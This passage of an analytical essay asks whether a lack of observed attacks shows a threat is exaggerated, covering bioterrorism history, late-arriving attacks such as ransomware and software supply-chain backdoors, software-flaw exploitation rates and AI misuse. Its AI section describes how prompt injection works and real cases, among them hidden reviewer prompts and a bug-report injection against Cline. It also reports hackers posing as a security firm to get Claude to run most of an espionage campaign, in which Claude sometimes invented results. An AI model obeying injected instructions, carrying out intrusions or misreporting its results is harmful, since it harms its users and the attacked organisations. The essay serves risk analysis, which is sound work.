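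The 2001 anthrax letters came to light much faster. *Epidemiologic Investigations of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, New Jersey, 2001* (Greene, Reefhuis and colleagues, 2002) found that contaminated letters passed through a New Jersey sorting centre on September 18 and October 9. *First Case of Bioterrorism-Related Inhalational Anthrax in the United States* (Traeger, Wiersma and colleagues, 2002) reports that the first case, in Florida, was confirmed on October 4. Because the patient had recently visited North Carolina, Maillard, Fischer and colleagues looked there for both natural and deliberate sources (*First Case of Bioterrorism-Related Inhalational Anthrax, Florida, 2001*, 2002). By October 4, at least seven other people were already ill. According to *Investigation of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, United States, 2001*, the earliest fell ill on September 22, but laboratory tests did not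 identify anthrax in any of the seven until October 12 or later.

Inhaled anthrax is so rare in the United States that a single case was enough to start an investigation. Salmonella is common, so even hundreds of cases did not look like a crime. The record may therefore be missing some small attacks that used common germs. Mass deaths would be impossible to overlook, but people might still disagree about the cause, as they do about Covid.

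### Skill and organisation

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, argues that the main obstacle to a large biological attack is tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire through practice and from colleagues rather than from written instructions. The physician Adalja (2015) writes in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?* that audiences at his talks almost always ask why nobody has carried out such an attack if it is so easy, and that he had no convincing answer until he found her work.

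Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, finds that this obstacle held back small programmes, such as South Africa's and Aum's, as well as large ones. Secrecy makes the obstacle worse, because people in hiding cannot freely share what they know. In a later book, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2015) concludes that developing these weapons is slow and expensive and rarely achieves the expected results, however much a programme spends. State programmes are especially good evidence for this because governments wanted the weapons, had plenty of money and did not have to fear their own police, so neither a lack of motive nor good policing can explain their disappointing results.

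Aum Shinrikyo's nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people, while its biological attacks caused no known deaths. The cult had the same leaders, money and motives in both cases. Danzig, Sageman and Leighton (2011), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, investigated why the results were so different, and their research included interviews with members on death row. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig explains that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, but working with bacteria takes a "hands-on feel". However, Aum is only one group, and it may have had better chemists than biologists.

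Attacks that only make people ill require much less skill. A nurse ran the Oregon operation, and the cult had no weapons experts. Some people also already have the skill needed for a deadlier attack, which is why Graham and Talent worried more about biologists turning to terrorism than about terrorists learning biology. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, sent the 2001 letters, although he died before he could stand trial. If the FBI was right, an expert carried out the only one of the three attacks that killed anyone.

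Lack of skill is probably the best explanation for the rarity of attacks so far, but this barrier may not last. In an interview summarised by George Mason University (2024), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley was optimistic, arguing that new technologies, including AI, do not remove the barrier because they create problems that take new expertise to solve. Graham and Talent, by contrast, expected advances in DNA synthesis to make it feasible to build nearly any virus whose genetic sequence was known. Both views can be right for a time, since someone who can build a virus may still be unable to turn it into a weapon. But a technology that could replace years of practice would weaken the barrier Ouagrham-Gormley describes, and the rarity of attacks before it would be weak evidence about the risk afterwards.

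### Motive

Terrorists may also prefer guns and bombs. Turner and colleagues cite an estimate that biological attacks make up 0.02% of terrorist attacks, and note that they usually cause fewer casualties than conventional ones. The Oregon cult lost interest in further large attacks, partly because health officials were watching more closely and partly because it had lost the election.

However, some groups have badly wanted biological weapons. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, concludes that repeated failures did not dissuade Aum. Al Qaeda spent several years trying to learn how to make biological weapons, as investigators discovered after American forces overran much of Afghanistan.

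The preference for conventional weapons also depends partly on how much skill it takes to make biological ones. A group that can kill people with a bomb has little reason to spend years in a laboratory, but it might choose differently if making biological weapons became easy. People's reluctance to kill indiscriminately would remain, but nobody knows how much protection that gives.

When Rees made his prediction, he expected thousands or even millions of people to be able to cause a biological catastrophe by 2020. Suppose a million people have been able to do so since the end of 2020. By the rule of three, six years without a mass-casualty attack give an upper bound of 0.5 attacks a year, or one a year for every two million capable people. If only 1,000 people are capable, the bound is one a year for every 2,000 capable people. We cannot tell from the lack of attacks whether many people are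 capable and almost all of them are harmless, or very few people are capable.

If the skill to carry out such attacks spreads, the danger would grow slowly if almost nobody wants to kill on that scale, but quickly if a lack of skill is all that has stopped people who do. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, worries about the second possibility. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes a warning that there may be many people who would eventually kill millions if they had an easy way to do it.

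### Policing and luck

The police broke up Aum after the subway attack, and the war in Afghanistan disrupted al Qaeda's programme. Both interventions may have prevented later attacks. But Aum had already released anthrax without the authorities realising, so policing does not explain why that attack failed.

American biodefence spending is also unlikely to explain much. The arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg writes in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* that the government set aside almost $30 billion within four years. Graham and Talent's commission complained that too little of the effort went into prevention. Vaccines and medicines can reduce the harm from an attack, and might discourage some attackers, but they do not physically stop anyone from trying.

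Policing can last as long as governments pay for it. It probably works better against groups, which have to recruit and communicate, than against a scientist working alone.

Luck is the least reassuring explanation, because there is no reason to expect it to continue. It is hard to say how large a part luck played. Takahashi and colleagues list several likely reasons why Aum's anthrax harmed nobody. If each was enough by itself to prevent harm, the cult could have corrected one mistake and still failed, so the attack's failure in Tokyo depended less on luck than it seems. But a group that keeps trying may eventually correct all of its mistakes.

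### Is the threat exaggerated?

Bain and Cirincione (2006), in *Exaggerating the Threat of Bioterrorism*, quote Leitenberg's charge that the risk of bioterrorism had been "systematically and deliberately exaggerated" for a decade. They add that fewer countries had biological weapons programmes than 15 years earlier, and that no state was known to have helped terrorists obtain such weapons. Leitenberg also complained that the government had spent billions with almost no analysis of the threat. According to a review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, he thought American policy was making the problem worse. More biodefence research could do this by giving more people the skills to carry out an attack, which is a serious concern if the 2001 anthrax letters came from a biodefence laboratory.

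The twenty years since then have supported Leitenberg's view of the near-term threat from terrorists. The philosopher David Thorstad criticises a much more extreme forecast, Toby Ord's estimate in *The Precipice* (2020) of about a 1 in 30 chance that an engineered pandemic would destroy humanity's long-term future within a century. Thorstad argues that this is far too high and that most experts think such a catastrophe is very unlikely this century. Critics reply that he has cited only a few groups of experts, and that some of those who play down the danger are talking about the near future. The absence of attacks cannot settle this dispute, because even at the rate Ord's figure implies, there is about a 99% chance of going 40 years without such a catastrophe.

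A few failed attempts tell us little about a rare and very severe event, as people who take the threat seriously often say. Bleek counts Aum's programme and the 2001 letters as the only two known efforts of their kind by anyone other than a state. If both were serious attempts that failed to cause mass casualties, the 95% upper bound on the chance of success is 78%, because two attempts that each had a 22% chance of failing would both fail about 5% of the time. But the sender of the letters named the disease and told recipients to take antibiotics, so they may not have wanted mass casualties. In that case there was only one failed attempt, and the upper bound is 95%.

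The sceptics' better evidence is that there have been so few attempts. Suppose there have been two in 40 years. If one attempt in ten would succeed, we should expect a mass-casualty attack about every 200 years, and the chance of seeing none in 40 years would be 82%. If half would succeed, we should expect one every 40 years, and the chance of seeing none would be 37%. The absence of a mass-casualty attack therefore favours the lower success rate by only about two to one. Even one attack every 200 years would mean an average of 5,000 deaths a year if each killed a million people, so someone who agrees with Leitenberg about the likelihood could still support a great deal of prevention.

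Recent assessments agree more about the past than about the future. In 2025 Turner and colleagues described bioterrorism as extremely rare but warned that small groups with few resources could carry out limited attacks. According to Transformer, informed people disagree about how much to worry about AI and biological weapons because no attack on the feared scale has happened. Researchers can learn more without waiting for such an attack by running supervised experiments with harmless substitutes, which can test whether new tools let untrained people do work that used to take years of practice.

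## Which predicted attacks came late, and what delayed them?

Those who doubted the forecasts of cyberwar and bioterrorism have mostly been right so far. But some warnings that seemed just as exaggerated came true after a long silence. Here are four:

| Warning | First large-scale attack | What had been missing |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers will devastate London when war begins (1930s) | September 1940, a year into the war | Bases close to Britain and a German decision to attack |
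| Viruses will encrypt files for ransom (1996) | 2013, after 17 years | An easy way to collect payment |
| Attackers can hide code in trusted software (1984) | 2017, after 33 years | Updates that reach thousands of organisations at once |
| Terrorists will use small drones as weapons (2004) | 2016, after 12 years | Cheap drones that anyone can fly |

### The bombing of London

In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister, told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through". In *The Expected Attack*, a chapter of the official history of Britain's wartime social services, Richard Titmuss describes how the forecasts grew. In 1924 the Air Staff, the Royal Air Force's planners, expected up to 100 tons of bombs on London on the first day of a war. By 1937 they thought Germany might drop as much as 3,500 tons.

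Officials assumed that each ton of bombs would cause 50 casualties, and that a third of the casualties would die. The figure of 50 came from just 18 raids on London in 1917 and 1918. By 1937, according to Titmuss's chapter *The Expected Consequences*, most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where it came from. That year, a government committee assumed that 60 days of bombing would kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million.

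Britain declared war in September 1939, but no mass attack on London followed, and many evacuated mothers and children soon went home. *The Road to Total War* (Sallagar, 1969) gives several reasons for the delay. Germany had no suitable bases until it conquered France and the Low Countries in 1940. Hitler also wanted to hold back the bombing of cities until the enemy was already defeated. Most importantly, he hoped Britain would make peace. The quiet autumn of 1939 was therefore almost no evidence about whether London would be bombed in the autumn of 1940, when Germany had the bases and Britain had refused to make peace.

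The attack came, but it was far less deadly than forecast. Bombing killed about 60,000 British civilians in the whole war, a tenth of the number the committee had assumed would die in two months. Germany dropped about twice the roughly 36,000 tons of bombs that the committee's figures imply, although over more than five years and mostly outside London. The main error was the assumption that each ton would cause 50 casualties. Titmuss estimates in *Arithmetic of Stress* that a ton of bombs on a large city caused 15 to 20.

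He thinks precautions, the delay itself and the uncritical use of thin evidence may each explain part of the difference. Officials also misjudged which problems the bombing would cause. They had asked for troops to control panicking crowds but were unprepared for homelessness, and bombs drove 35 people from their homes for every person they killed.

### Ransomware

In 1989 the biologist Joseph Popp posted floppy disks to people who had attended a conference on AIDS. The disks carried a program that scrambled the names of the victim's files and demanded money to restore them. The encryption failed because the program contained the key, and experts could find it.

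Young and Yung (1996), in *Cryptovirology*, showed how an attacker could avoid this mistake. The attacker creates a pair of keys, a public one that locks data and a private one that unlocks it, and puts only the public key in the virus. On each computer, the virus encrypts the files with a new random key, locks that key with the public one and erases the unlocked copy. The victim has to send the locked key to the attacker, who unlocks it in return for a ransom. Studying the virus doesn't help, because it never contained the private key, and one victim's key won't unlock another's files.

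Young and Yung built a working version for the Macintosh, so the method was ready in 1996. But in their account the victim telephoned the attacker, and they discussed electronic money as a future possibility. In a later article, also called *Cryptovirology*, they recall being told that no victim would ever pay. A reviewer found their 2004 book on the subject of "little practical use" to malware researchers.

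Criminals tried small-scale ransomware in the following years, often with weak encryption. The first great success was CryptoLocker in 2013, which accepted bitcoin and made $27 million in two months. Digital currency had clearly removed an obstacle, but bitcoin had existed since 2009, so the earlier lack of digital currency can't fully explain the delay.

The Atlantic Council's *Behind the rise of ransomware* (2022) argues that a good payment system mattered less at this stage than access to victims. CryptoLocker's creators controlled one of the world's largest networks of hijacked computers. Other crimes were also becoming less profitable. Banks had improved their defences against fraud, and the price of a stolen credit card fell from $25 in 2011 to $6 in 2016. Ransomware profits grew again when gangs stopped demanding a few hundred dollars from individuals and began attacking whole organisations.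 One gang, REvil, is thought to have made $100 million in 2020.

Young and Yung were right about the method and about electronic money, but they gave no date and did not estimate how much criminals would earn. Someone watching for a new way to pay would have started worrying in 2009, which was four years early but still much better than concluding from 13 quiet years that nobody would ever pay.

### Tampering with trusted software

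Ken Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, described another attack in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Programmers write source code that people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into instructions for the computer. Thompson explained how to make a compiler that adds a secret way in whenever it translates the login program. The compiler also adds this trick to any new version of itself, so the attacker can delete it from the source code. Thompson concluded, in a passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015), that no amount of checking source code will protect you from code you can't trust.

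The basic idea already worked, and he was not predicting a date. Young and Yung cite a 1974 case in which somebody inserted hidden code into the Multics operating system, and the altered version went to every site that used Multics. The reward grew later, because thousands of companies now install updates from the same supplier automatically, so an attacker who corrupts one update can reach all of them.

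NotPetya spread in this way in 2017. In 2020, about 18,000 customers of the software company SolarWinds installed an update in which Russian intelligence had hidden a backdoor. The attackers had swapped a file while SolarWinds was compiling the program, so its programmers would not have seen the change in their source code. In 2024, an attacker who had spent more than two years winning a volunteer's trust tried something similar with xz, a small compression tool that much of the internet relies on. Part of the malicious code was only in the packaged release, not in the source code that other volunteers normally read. Thompson's warning about source code was right, although neither attacker needed his self-copying compiler.

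It is less certain that these attacks were rare before 2017. The SolarWinds update had been circulating for months when a security company discovered it while investigating a break-in to its own network. An engineer found the xz attack because his logins were taking half a second too long. If discovery depends on this much skill and luck, some earlier attacks may have gone undetected.

### Small drones

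In 2004 the Russian arms control researcher Eugene Miasnikov warned that terrorists could use small unmanned aircraft, which then took unusual skill. Aum Shinrikyo had bought remote-controlled helicopters in the 1990s, apparently to spray chemicals, and crashed them in testing. Smartphones later made sensors, batteries and satellite navigation cheap, and by 2013 shops were selling drones that could hover steadily on their own.

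In October 2016 a booby-trapped drone belonging to Islamic State killed two Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq. Within months, the group was regularly dropping grenades from shop-bought drones around Mosul. The warnings had been mainly about terrorists, but armies have since used small drones to kill far more people, above all in Ukraine.

### Why the quiet years were misleading

Each of these attacks needed several things at once, and attacks stayed rare while any of those things was missing or scarce. People who thought there was little immediate danger were therefore often right, but they were wrong if they assumed that attacks would stay rare.

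Suppose an attack is impossible until some component becomes available, which has about a 5% chance of happening each year. After that, attacks average one a year. If 20 years have passed without an attack, there is a 95% chance that the component is still missing. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.5 attacks over the next ten years, but under these assumptions we should expect 2.5. There is a 61% chance of no attacks in those ten years, and if there are any, there will be more than six on average.

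A constant-risk rule puts the chance that the quiet ends in the next year at about 5%, however long the quiet has lasted, while under Laplace's rule that chance keeps falling. Both rules fail here because the conditions that follow were not present during the quiet years.

Watching for the missing component is therefore better than counting quiet years. Britain could do this in 1940, because everyone knew when German forces reached the Channel coast. But people have to name the component beforehand, because something always changes in the years before an attack, which makes it easy to pick out a cause afterwards. Of the four cases, ransomware is the best evidence that naming the component early can work, because Young and Yung discussed electronic money long before criminals used it.

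### How often do possible attacks happen?

These four cases are memorable because the attacks eventually came. We can't use them to estimate how often an absence of observed attacks is misleading, because nobody keeps a full list of the predicted attacks that never happened.

The public catalogue of software security flaws, called CVE, comes closer to a complete list of possible attacks. A published flaw normally gets a CVE number whether or not anyone has used it in an attack, so each entry is in effect a warning that an attack is possible. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) had 418,263 of these records in November 2026 and found evidence that attackers had used 3,690 of the flaws, or 0.9%.

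Other estimates are higher. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* found that about 6% of 237,687 flaws had ever been seen exploited. Mertens (2026), in *Handling the CVE Flood With EPSS*, gives 5% to 7%. The gap probably comes mostly from what counts as evidence. Cyentia used millions of observations from a worldwide network of contributors, while Bonhomme and Dulaunoy relied on catalogues of exploited flaws and on reported sightings.

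Such catalogues miss many exploited flaws. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, reports that the security company VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 newly exploited flaws against its decoy computers in the first half of 2026, only 12 of which were on the US government's list. Decoys probably miss attackers who carefully choose a single victim.

The dates are also unreliable. In almost two thirds of Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's cases, the earliest date is the day a catalogue listed the flaw, and the attacks may have begun years earlier. In the first version of their data, 40% of the exploitation dates were wrong because a program had recorded the publication of attack code as an attack.

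Even if the true share of published flaws that are exploited is several times Cyentia's 6%, most never lead to an attack. Widespread attacks are rarer still. In Cyentia's study, fewer than 5% of the exploited flaws, or less than 0.3% of all published flaws, were used against more than one organisation in ten.

The share can also fall without any drop in attacks. Garrity's ratio of newly exploited flaws to newly published ones fell from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. But the number of newly exploited flaws rose by 10% over the previous six months. The ratio fell because the number of published flaws rose by 45%.

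AI is one reason for the growth in published flaws. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied large American firms with early access to an Anthropic model that is very good at finding flaws. Their disclosures more than doubled relative to those of Chinese and Russian technology firms, but the number of flaws that attackers exploited did not change. Defenders may have been finding flaws that attackers did not know about. The result is also early, since attackers sometimes take years to exploit a flaw.

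### What the base rate says about a predicted attack

If all we know about an attack is that a researcher has shown it is possible, the record of software flaws suggests starting with a probability of a few percent that anyone will ever be seen using it. That probability falls slowly as time passes without an observed attack. In Cyentia's data, half of the flaws that attackers eventually used were first attacked within 139 days, so a flaw that starts at 6% should still be at about 3% after 139 days without an observed attack. Old flaws don't become safe either, as 38% of current attempts are against flaws published more than ten years ago.

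The share of flaws that attackers exploit should be higher when they already have what they need. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found public attack code for 36% of exploited flaws. An earlier study they cite, by Householder and colleagues, found such code for only about 4% of all flaws. Together, these figures imply that attackers exploit about 8% of the flaws with public code, compared with 0.9% of flaws in general. The estimate is rough because the two studies cover different years and some of the code appeared only after the attacks had started. But it fits the idea that a missing component holds many attacks back.

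Fixing flaws still makes sense even though attackers exploit few of them. Some flaws go unused because of precautions, since companies often publish a flaw together with a repair. Attackers also need only one flaw that works. If each flaw independently has a 1% chance of being exploited somewhere, an organisation with 500 unrepaired flaws has a 99% chance that at least one of them is exploited somewhere.

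For the same reason, the base rate applies much better to narrow warnings than to broad ones. A warning about one flaw comes true only if attackers choose that flaw over all the others, whereas a warning that criminals will extort money by encrypting files comes true if any of thousands of flaws lets them in. The warnings about the four late attacks at the start of this section were all broad, so a few percent would have been too low a starting estimate for them. Nobody has a complete list of broad warnings from which to calculate a better estimate.

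## What does the record of AI misuse so far show?

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue almost any passage of text. The company held back the full version because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released larger versions in stages and watched for harm. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, misuse of the second-largest version could have changed its release plan. The company released the full version in November, and OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* lists "no strong evidence of misuse so far" among its findings.

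This was an early and fairly careful use of the argument from silence about AI. OpenAI conceded that it could not be aware of every threat, and expected misuse to become more likely as the text became more reliable and coherent. But the second-largest version had been public for less than three months, so there had been little opportunity for misuse. Detection was also poor. In the last days of October 2019, a Harvard student named Max Weiss used GPT-2 to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Medicaid in Idaho and submitted them to a government website. They made up more than half of the comments on the proposal. Weiss was running an experiment and told the officials himself.

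Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent behind the caution but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, replied that the field needed examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody had to create them.

Researchers have since made many more predictions about how people would misuse or attack AI systems. Here are five:

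| Forecast | Seen by late 2026 | Would people notice? | What has held attackers back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes will swing elections | Many AI-made ads, but none known to have decided an election | They would see the fake, but not a small effect on votes | Voters are hard to persuade, and older kinds of fake are cheap |
| Hidden instructions will hijack AI assistants | Several real cases | Often not | Early assistants could do little |
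| Altered inputs will fool classifiers | Few attacks using the researchers' methods | Rarely, if the attack works | Simpler tricks work |
| AI will carry out break-ins | Dozens of reported cases | Sometimes, especially the AI's supplier | Unreliable models, which have improved |
| AI will help novices make biological weapons | No known attack | They would notice mass deaths, but perhaps not preparations | Practical skill, and perhaps safeguards |

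### Election deepfakes

In January 2024, the World Economic Forum published a survey in which about 1,500 experts ranked false information, including deepfakes (realistic fake images, recordings or videos made with AI), as the most severe global risk of the next two years. Dozens of countries were about to vote. A deepfake recording of a party leader discussing how to rig the vote had already spread in Slovakia two days before its 2023 election. His party lost, but nobody has shown that the recording changed the result.

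Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, reviewed 78 cases of AI use in the 2024 elections. In half of them, nobody was trying to deceive voters. For example, one candidate who had lost his voice used AI to speak. In most of the deceptive cases, the content would have been cheap to produce without AI, by hiring an actor or editing a photograph.

Two years later, campaigns were using AI on a much larger scale. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) puts that spending at more than 3,000 times the amount in the 2024 cycle, which implies that campaigns spent less than about $62,000 in 2024. About 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. Anyone who argued in 2024 that campaigns had no use for AI would have been wrong within two years.

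But not all of the $187 million spent on AI-made ads went to deepfakes. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes uses that range from substitutes for stock footage to a fabricated monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas. More than 70% of the AI campaign videos carried no disclosure, partly because only some states require one, as *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Ridout and Franz, 2026) explains. Researchers therefore have to spot the AI themselves, so *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) gives its count of 164 ads in early September as a minimum. Such counts may also miss fakes that spread through private messages.

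The ads are easier to observe than their effect on voters, and the best evidence of that effect comes from experiments. Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger showed Americans a deepfake of a politician in a scandal that never happened. Nearly half believed it, but about as many believed the same story when it was presented as text or audio. In 59 experiments on ordinary political ads, Alexander Coppock and colleagues (2020) found that seeing an ad changed people's choice of candidate by less than one percentage point on average. Both studies predate current video tools, so they are better evidence of how hard voters are to persuade than of how convincing fakes have become.

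Suppose a deepfake shifts the votes of 0.7% of the people who see it, and a fifth of voters see it. The total shift is 0.14 percentage points, which would decide only a very close election and would be too small for any analyst to find in the results. So the fact that no deepfake is known to have swung an election is good evidence against large effects but almost no evidence against small ones.

Deepfakes have done clearer harm in fraud. In January 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call in which all the other participants were deepfakes of his colleagues. A thief needs to fool only one person briefly, whereas a political campaign has to change thousands of minds under scrutiny from opponents and journalists.

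### Prompt injection

In September 2022 the programmer Simon Willison named an attack that people had just begun to demonstrate on chatbots "prompt injection". In its more dangerous form, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as an email or a web page, and the system follows them instead of its user's. The attack works because a language model receives the user's request and the material as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell which parts are instructions to follow. Willison warned that this would become serious once people gave AI assistants access to their email and files.

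For the next two years, nearly all the examples were demonstrations or jokes. This was weak evidence of safety, because few assistants could do anything worth hijacking, such as forwarding a user's email. Serious exposure began when companies connected assistants to private data and let them take actions.

In June 2025, Microsoft fixed a flaw, known as EchoLeak, that would have let an attacker extract a company's data by emailing an employee who used its Copilot assistant. The employee did not have to click on anything. Researchers had found the flaw, and Microsoft said it had affected no customers. In July, the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers containing hidden instructions, often in white text, telling AI reviewers to praise them. These attacks targeted reviewers who had delegated their work to a chatbot. The same month, a hacker slipped instructions to delete users' files into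 Amazon's coding assistant, but a mistake in the code stopped them from working.

An attack in February 2026 got further. The makers of Cline, a programming assistant, were using an AI model to sort bug reports. A security researcher, Adnan Khan, discovered that anyone could put instructions in a report's title and make the model run their code, which gave them a possible route to the credentials that Cline's makers used to publish updates. Days after Khan announced this, somebody used stolen credentials to publish an altered version of Cline that installed an extra program. People downloaded it about 4,000 times in eight hours. The extra program was not malicious, but the attacker could have installed one that was.

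These cases were discovered because the hidden text or the altered software was public. If an assistant sends a document to the wrong address, its records may look like those of normal work. Thefts like this are probably rarely detected, so the short list of known cases is weak evidence of how many there have been. Willison correctly predicted the mechanism, and the timing depended on how much people let their assistants do, which is still increasing.

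### Adversarial examples

By contrast, researchers have studied "adversarial examples" since 2013 and attackers have shown little interest. These are inputs that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier gets them wrong. In a simple method from 2014, the attacker works out how the classifier's error L changes with each pixel of an image x, and then moves every pixel a tiny distance ε in the direction that increases the error:

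altered image = x + ε × sign(∂L/∂x)

Each change is tiny, but together they push the classifier's answer in the same direction. In the paper's best-known example, an altered picture of a panda still looked like a panda, but the classifier labeled it a gibbon with 99% confidence. In 2017, another team put stickers on a stop sign that caused a classifier to label it a speed limit sign in about 85% of the frames filmed from a moving car. Many people concluded that vandals would soon cause crashes.

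Justin Gilmer and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that a vandal who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it down. This also works on human drivers and requires no knowledge of the car's software.

Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues found the same preference among criminals in "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" (2022). They examined fraudulent web pages that had given trouble to a company's phishing detector, which used machine learning to recognise copied logos. The criminals had blurred, cropped or omitted the logo. Nothing suggested that they had calculated anything like the formula above. Attackers usually can't see the model they want to fool, and it is typically only one layer of a system that also includes blocklists and human analysts. They also have little reason to pay a specialist when a free trick works often enough.

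Successful evasion leaves few traces, because a filter doesn't separately record what it wrongly lets through. But Apruzzese and colleagues looked where evasion was happening and found attackers using cruder methods than the researchers' own, which is much better evidence than a lack of reports. This supports the narrow conclusion that classifiers are as easy to fool as researchers said, and that attackers do fool them but rarely need the researchers' methods. Attackers might need those methods where crude tricks stop working.

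### Break-ins run by AI

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), 26 researchers looked about five years ahead and expected attackers to use AI to automate hacking. The security writer Daniel Miessler's tracker, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), lists only five cyberattacks from 2023, the end of that period, in which attackers used AI or probably did. Most of the tracker's early entries involve fake voices and faces, or hackers asking a chatbot for help.

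The first well-known case of AI carrying out most of a cyberattack was reported in November 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's model, Claude, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The hackers told Claude that they were a security firm testing defences. Claude then carried out 80% to 90% of the operation independently, according to Paul, Weiss' summary, *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*. Only a few of the break-ins succeeded, and Claude sometimes invented results, such as passwords that didn't work.

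Some security experts were sceptical, as PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reported. They complained that Anthropic had not published the technical details that would let others check the story, and a company that sells AI has some interest in showing how capable it is. That was a reasonable doubt about a single case from a single source, but other companies have since described similar attacks:

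- The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) covers three campaigns that the security company TrendAI analysed.
- A hacker reportedly used AI agents to break into more than 100 company websites for about $50, according to International Business Times UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026).
- One person with 12 AI agents attacked organisations in 11 countries, including Taiwan's emergency services, as described in Acronis' *BOSSAI*.

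Miessler's tracker shows how quickly the reports have grown:

| Year | Reported attacks using AI | AI did some of the attack work itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to November 17 | 177 | 79 |

By its own account, the site counts only what people noticed and wrote up. Only 57 of the 289 cases were reported by two or more independent publishers. Some of the growth may come from security companies looking harder, since AI attacks make good publicity. But the share of cases in which AI carried out attack work rose from 16% in 2025 to 45% in 2026, and more reporting of the same mix of attacks would not have changed that share.

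Anthropic could see the 2025 campaign because the hackers were using its model. Hackers who run a downloadable model on their own computers leave no usage records with a supplier, so investigators have to infer the use of AI from the code or the speed of the attack. Miessler (2026) counts 154 free programs for directing AI models in attacks in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*. The known cases probably overrepresent attackers who were careless or who used a closely monitored service.

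It is less clear how much extra harm has resulted. Edelman, in *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, compared polls from June and September 2026 and found no detectable rise in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. But International Business Times' *AI-Powered Cyberattacks Are Overwhelming Security Firms, Leaving Hacking Victims Without Help* (2026) describes a Reuters survey that found sharp increases in incidents and strain on response teams.

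Both can be true, because the polls surveyed individuals while response teams mostly work for organisations. Polls also miss modest changes. If each poll had 1,000 respondents and 10% reported an incident in June, nearly 13% would have had to report one in September for the rise to be statistically significant. The response firms also benefit from being seen as in demand.

AI has mostly accelerated attacks that defenders already knew, according to the research in THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026). That is reassuring about new methods, but organisations that struggled with the old attacks now face more of them. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other firms warned that AI attacks were about to scale up, according to Riley's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to scale* (2026). Many of these firms sell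 AI or protection from it, so they may have a commercial interest in the warning, but attacks using AI had already been observed by then.

### The outages of November 2026

Even when a failure is very visible, it may be unclear whether anyone caused it. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes a week in which one large system after another failed. Microsoft's email and office software went down around the world on November 11. Two days later, a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours, the longest nationwide halt in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency also had failures within days.

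To many people, the outages looked like the cyberattack experts had been predicting. The government said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that hackers had caused them. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer, and JPMorgan blamed a software bug.

How far to trust investigators' findings about the cause of an outage depends partly on how common attacks are. Suppose that 1% of large outages are attacks, and that investigators recognise 80% of attacks but mistake 2% of ordinary faults for attacks. Of 1,000 outages, 10 are attacks. Investigators identify eight of these but also blame attackers for about 20 faults, so most of their accusations are false. When they find no attack, they are right 99.8% of the time, mostly because attacks are rare. If 30% of outages were attacks, 8% of the "no attack" findings would be wrong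 at the same error rates.

Early findings are also less reliable than later ones, and victims have reasons to prefer some explanations to others. In Poland, more than seven months passed before the public learned about a sabotaged turbine. In the same month as the outages, hackers did break into an unclassified CIA system, and the public learned of it from the press. Nobody had publicly identified the hackers by November 25.

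AI may have contributed to one of the outages without any attack. In October, AI helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, and organisations hurried to repair them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some of the NSA's systems did not come back up after such repairs. Organisations have many flaws to repair. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, counts about 1,300 serious ones that notable organisations disclosed in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic's Mythos model. Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, finds it more frightening that the outages were not attacks. Frequent accidental failures also make it easier to mistake a real attack for an accident.

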